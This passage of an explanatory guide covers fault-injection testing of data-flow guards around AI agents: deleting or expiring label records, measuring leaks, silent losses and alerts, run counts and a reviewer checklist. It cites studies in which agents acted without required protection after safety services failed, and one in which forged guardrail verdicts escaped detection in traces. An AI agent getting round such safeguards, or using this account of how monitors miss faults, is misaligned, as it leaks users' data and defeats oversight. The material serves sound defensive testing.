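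A tester can also inspect the labels directly. In a test from *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), one call stores a personnel record and a later call, whose inputs are all public, retrieves it. The result is labeled "hr", so the policy engine refuses to send it to a public destination. In a control run with only public data, the result has no restrictive label and goes through. The control is necessary because a policy engine that refused everything would pass the first half of the test. Ana's firm could run a similar pair of tests at every crossing on its map.

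### Why the tester has to cause the faults

Suppose a guard allows every theft whenever a label record has expired, but this happens in only one task in 10,000. The probability that 300 ordinary test tasks include no expired record is

0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

The guard would almost certainly pass. A low leak rate with no injected faults shows how the model and the policy perform while tracking is intact, but it does not measure the effects of fragmentation.

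Jepsen, a project that Kyle Kingsbury started in 2013, tests databases by causing faults. Client programs send operations to a small cluster while another program, the "nemesis", cuts network links, kills or pauses processes and changes clocks. Jepsen records when each operation started and finished, and whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown outcome. A checker then looks for results that violate the database's stated guarantees. In one common test, clients add unique numbers to a set, and a final read after the network recovers shows whether any confirmed numbers are missing.

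A task's read records form the same kind of set, so a confirmed record that later vanishes is a lost label. For a guard, the tester also has to check each send during the fault, because a correct record after recovery comes too late. In the following tests, the script has Ana's assistant read email 881 and open the contract, and then asks to send the contract to the outsider:

| Fault | How to cause it | Correct result |
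|---|---|---|
| Dropped label | Delete email 881's record after the store confirms it | The guard answers "unknown", refuses and names the record |
| Delayed write | Hold back the store's confirmation for a minute | The email's text stays out of the context until the confirmation arrives |
| Restarted guard | Kill the guard after both reads and start a new copy | The new copy recovers the context label or refuses |
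| Isolated replica | Cut one replica off and direct the request to it | The guard refuses and reports any missing records or lost contact |
| Expired record | Make a record's lifetime shorter than a pause in the task | The guard refuses and reports the expiry |
| Old protocol version | Make the reads through an MCP client that uses sessions and the send through one that doesn't | The guard finds both reads under the same task identifier, or refuses |

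The tester must confirm that each fault took effect, since a deletion command that silently failed would produce a perfect score. After repairing the damage, the tester should ask the agent to send Ben a harmless summary. If the guard still blocks it, the guard hasn't recovered properly.

### Start with the error handlers

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, offer some guidance on where to look first. They studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

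In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it incorrectly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the failures. In 25% of them, the code ignored the error or only logged it. A guard has the same fault if it catches a timeout from the label store, logs it and continues with an empty list of records.

Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from each error handler to a test that triggers it, because randomly injected faults may never reach the faulty code. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the 198 failures they studied, and a unit test could reproduce 77%.

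However, 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. A guard might handle a restart and an expired record separately but fail when the restart comes before the expiry. The six faults in the table give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, which a script can easily run. The study covers outages and lost data in ordinary databases, so its percentages don't predict how often guards leak. It's still a strong reason to test error handling before anything more unusual.

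Faults can also change what the agent does. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) caused failures in protective services, such as the scanner that checks a file before an upload. Agents then acted without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults and 9 of 247 with random faults. They still finished the requested task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that checked only for task completion would have missed most of these cases.

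In a later experiment with 864 runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred when nothing enforced the requirement as the agent acted. The 576 runs with an enforced gate had no losses. A tester should therefore keep watching after the guard refuses, in case the agent finds a tool that the guard doesn't cover.

### Four measures

The two results that matter in each run with an injected fault are whether forbidden data left the system and whether someone received an alert identifying the lost record within a preset time limit.

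| | Correct alert in time | No correct alert in time |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden data left | Leak | Leak and silent loss |
| Guard refused the send | Loud refusal | Silent loss |

From these results, the firm can report four measures for each fault:

- **Leaks:** the share of runs in which forbidden data reached someone not entitled to it.
- **Silent losses:** the share in which a needed record was missing and nobody received a correct alert in time, whether or not data left.
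- **Loud refusals:** the share in which the guard refused and the right alert arrived in time.
- **Time to alert:** the time from the loss of the record to the arrival of the alert, with the median, the longest time and the number of runs that produced no alert.

A run belongs in a separate count if the fault never took effect or the script crashed before the send. Liu treats such runs as inconclusive rather than as successful defences.

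Suppose the firm runs the expired-record test 300 times. The contract never leaks, and every run ends in a refusal, but only 288 of the refusals raise an alert. The other 12 losses (4%) are silent, so engineers wouldn't know that those records had disappeared.

Tests should measure time to alert from when the record is lost, not from when the guard refuses. If a record disappears at 9:20 and the guard looks for it only when the agent tries to send something at 10:02, the time to alert is at least 42 minutes. Regularly checking for gaps in the record numbers would shorten this delay.

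Tests should measure detection time up to when the responsible person gets the alert, not when the error is logged, because an error message in a log can be missed. In the systems that Yuan and colleagues studied, 76% of failures printed an explicit error message, but the median failure among the 73 they reproduced generated 824 log messages.

Logs may also contain no sign of the fault. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, changed a guardrail's verdict to "pass" in 25 runs where it should have blocked a request. They gave the traces to five language models and asked what had gone wrong. Each model listed the bypassed guardrail among its top three guesses in at most one run, because a forged pass looks like a real one. A tester therefore needs a separate record of every injected fault. The guard should also log the records and count that led to each verdict,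 so that an investigator can check it later.

### How many runs are enough

If a fault causes a leak with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 300 runs without a leak,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

When a test finds no leaks in *n* runs, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/*n*. For the MCPHunt path on which GPT-5.4 moved no secrets in 39 runs, this gives 3/39, or about 8%. Li and colleagues report 9.0%, using a slightly different formula. A small test can therefore find no leaks even when the true leak rate is substantial.

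The bound applies only to the fault tested, so 300 runs with dropped labels give no bound for isolated replicas. If the firm instead divides 300 runs equally among six faults, each fault gets 50 runs and its bound rises to about 5.8%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the guard is ordinary code and the script never changes, 300 repetitions count as one test. The tester should vary the task, the source, the replica and the moment of the fault. Even then, the bound describes the average over the tested conditions, and an attacker will look for the worst condition.

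### What published benchmarks break

No published agent benchmark appears to delete, delay or expire the label records of a running guard. This conclusion is tentative because it is based on keyword searches of preprints, which could easily miss company test suites and papers that use other terms.

Most fault tests for agents break something around the guard:

- *ReliabilityBench* (2026) makes tools and the services behind them fail.
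- *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the responses that tools return.
- *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds wrong content, delays and malformed data to MCP tool calls.
- *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies faulty messages between agents.

A few studies come closer to testing for lost labels. Zhang and colleagues altered the guardrail's verdict but not the records behind it. Liu removed 16 security mechanisms one at a time and also tested missing and wrong labels on real MCP servers. Every configuration leaked when a label was missing or wrong, which is direct evidence that these controls depend on their labels. But supplying a bad label doesn't test whether a system detects the loss of a good one partway through a task.

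Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated the gradual loss of taint marks in a system where a mark triggers human review and a separate, strict monitor limits what the agent may do. As the share of marks that survived fell from 100% to zero, average harm from a fully compromised model rose from 0.22 to 0.69 on a ten-point scale. Severe actions stayed at zero because the monitor blocked them. With a weaker monitor and human review reserved mainly for marked tasks, the same loss raised severe actions from 1.5% to 7.7% of runs. The figures depend on assumptions about reviewers and attackers, but they support testing what still protects the data when every mark is gone.

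*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of origin records. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the review as curated, not exhaustive. For now, a firm that wants to test its guard's records will probably have to write its own tests.

### Acceptance checklist

Someone reviewing another team's system can ask for the following:

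1. **Coverage.** Compare the test results with the map of sources, sinks and label stores. Reject any path that has no test.
2. **A known leak.** Have the team turn off the guard in a test system and send a canary out. The search must find it.
3. **Results by path.** Ask for the leak rate on each data path, not just the average.
4. **Forced attempts.** Check that a script requested the forbidden sends, and that matching harmless sends went through.
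5. **Confirmed faults.** For each of the six faults, ask for proof that it took effect and for the four measures, with inconclusive runs listed separately.
6. **Enough runs.** Look for at least 300 varied runs without a leak for each fault, or a clearly stated weaker bound.
7. **Useful alerts.** Read several alerts. Each should identify the missing record and its expected source without revealing private text.
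8. **Total loss.** Have the team empty the label store during a task. Every later send in that task should stop until someone recovers the labels.
9. **A surprise.** Choose a record yourself, delete it without telling the team which one, and time how long they take to name it.
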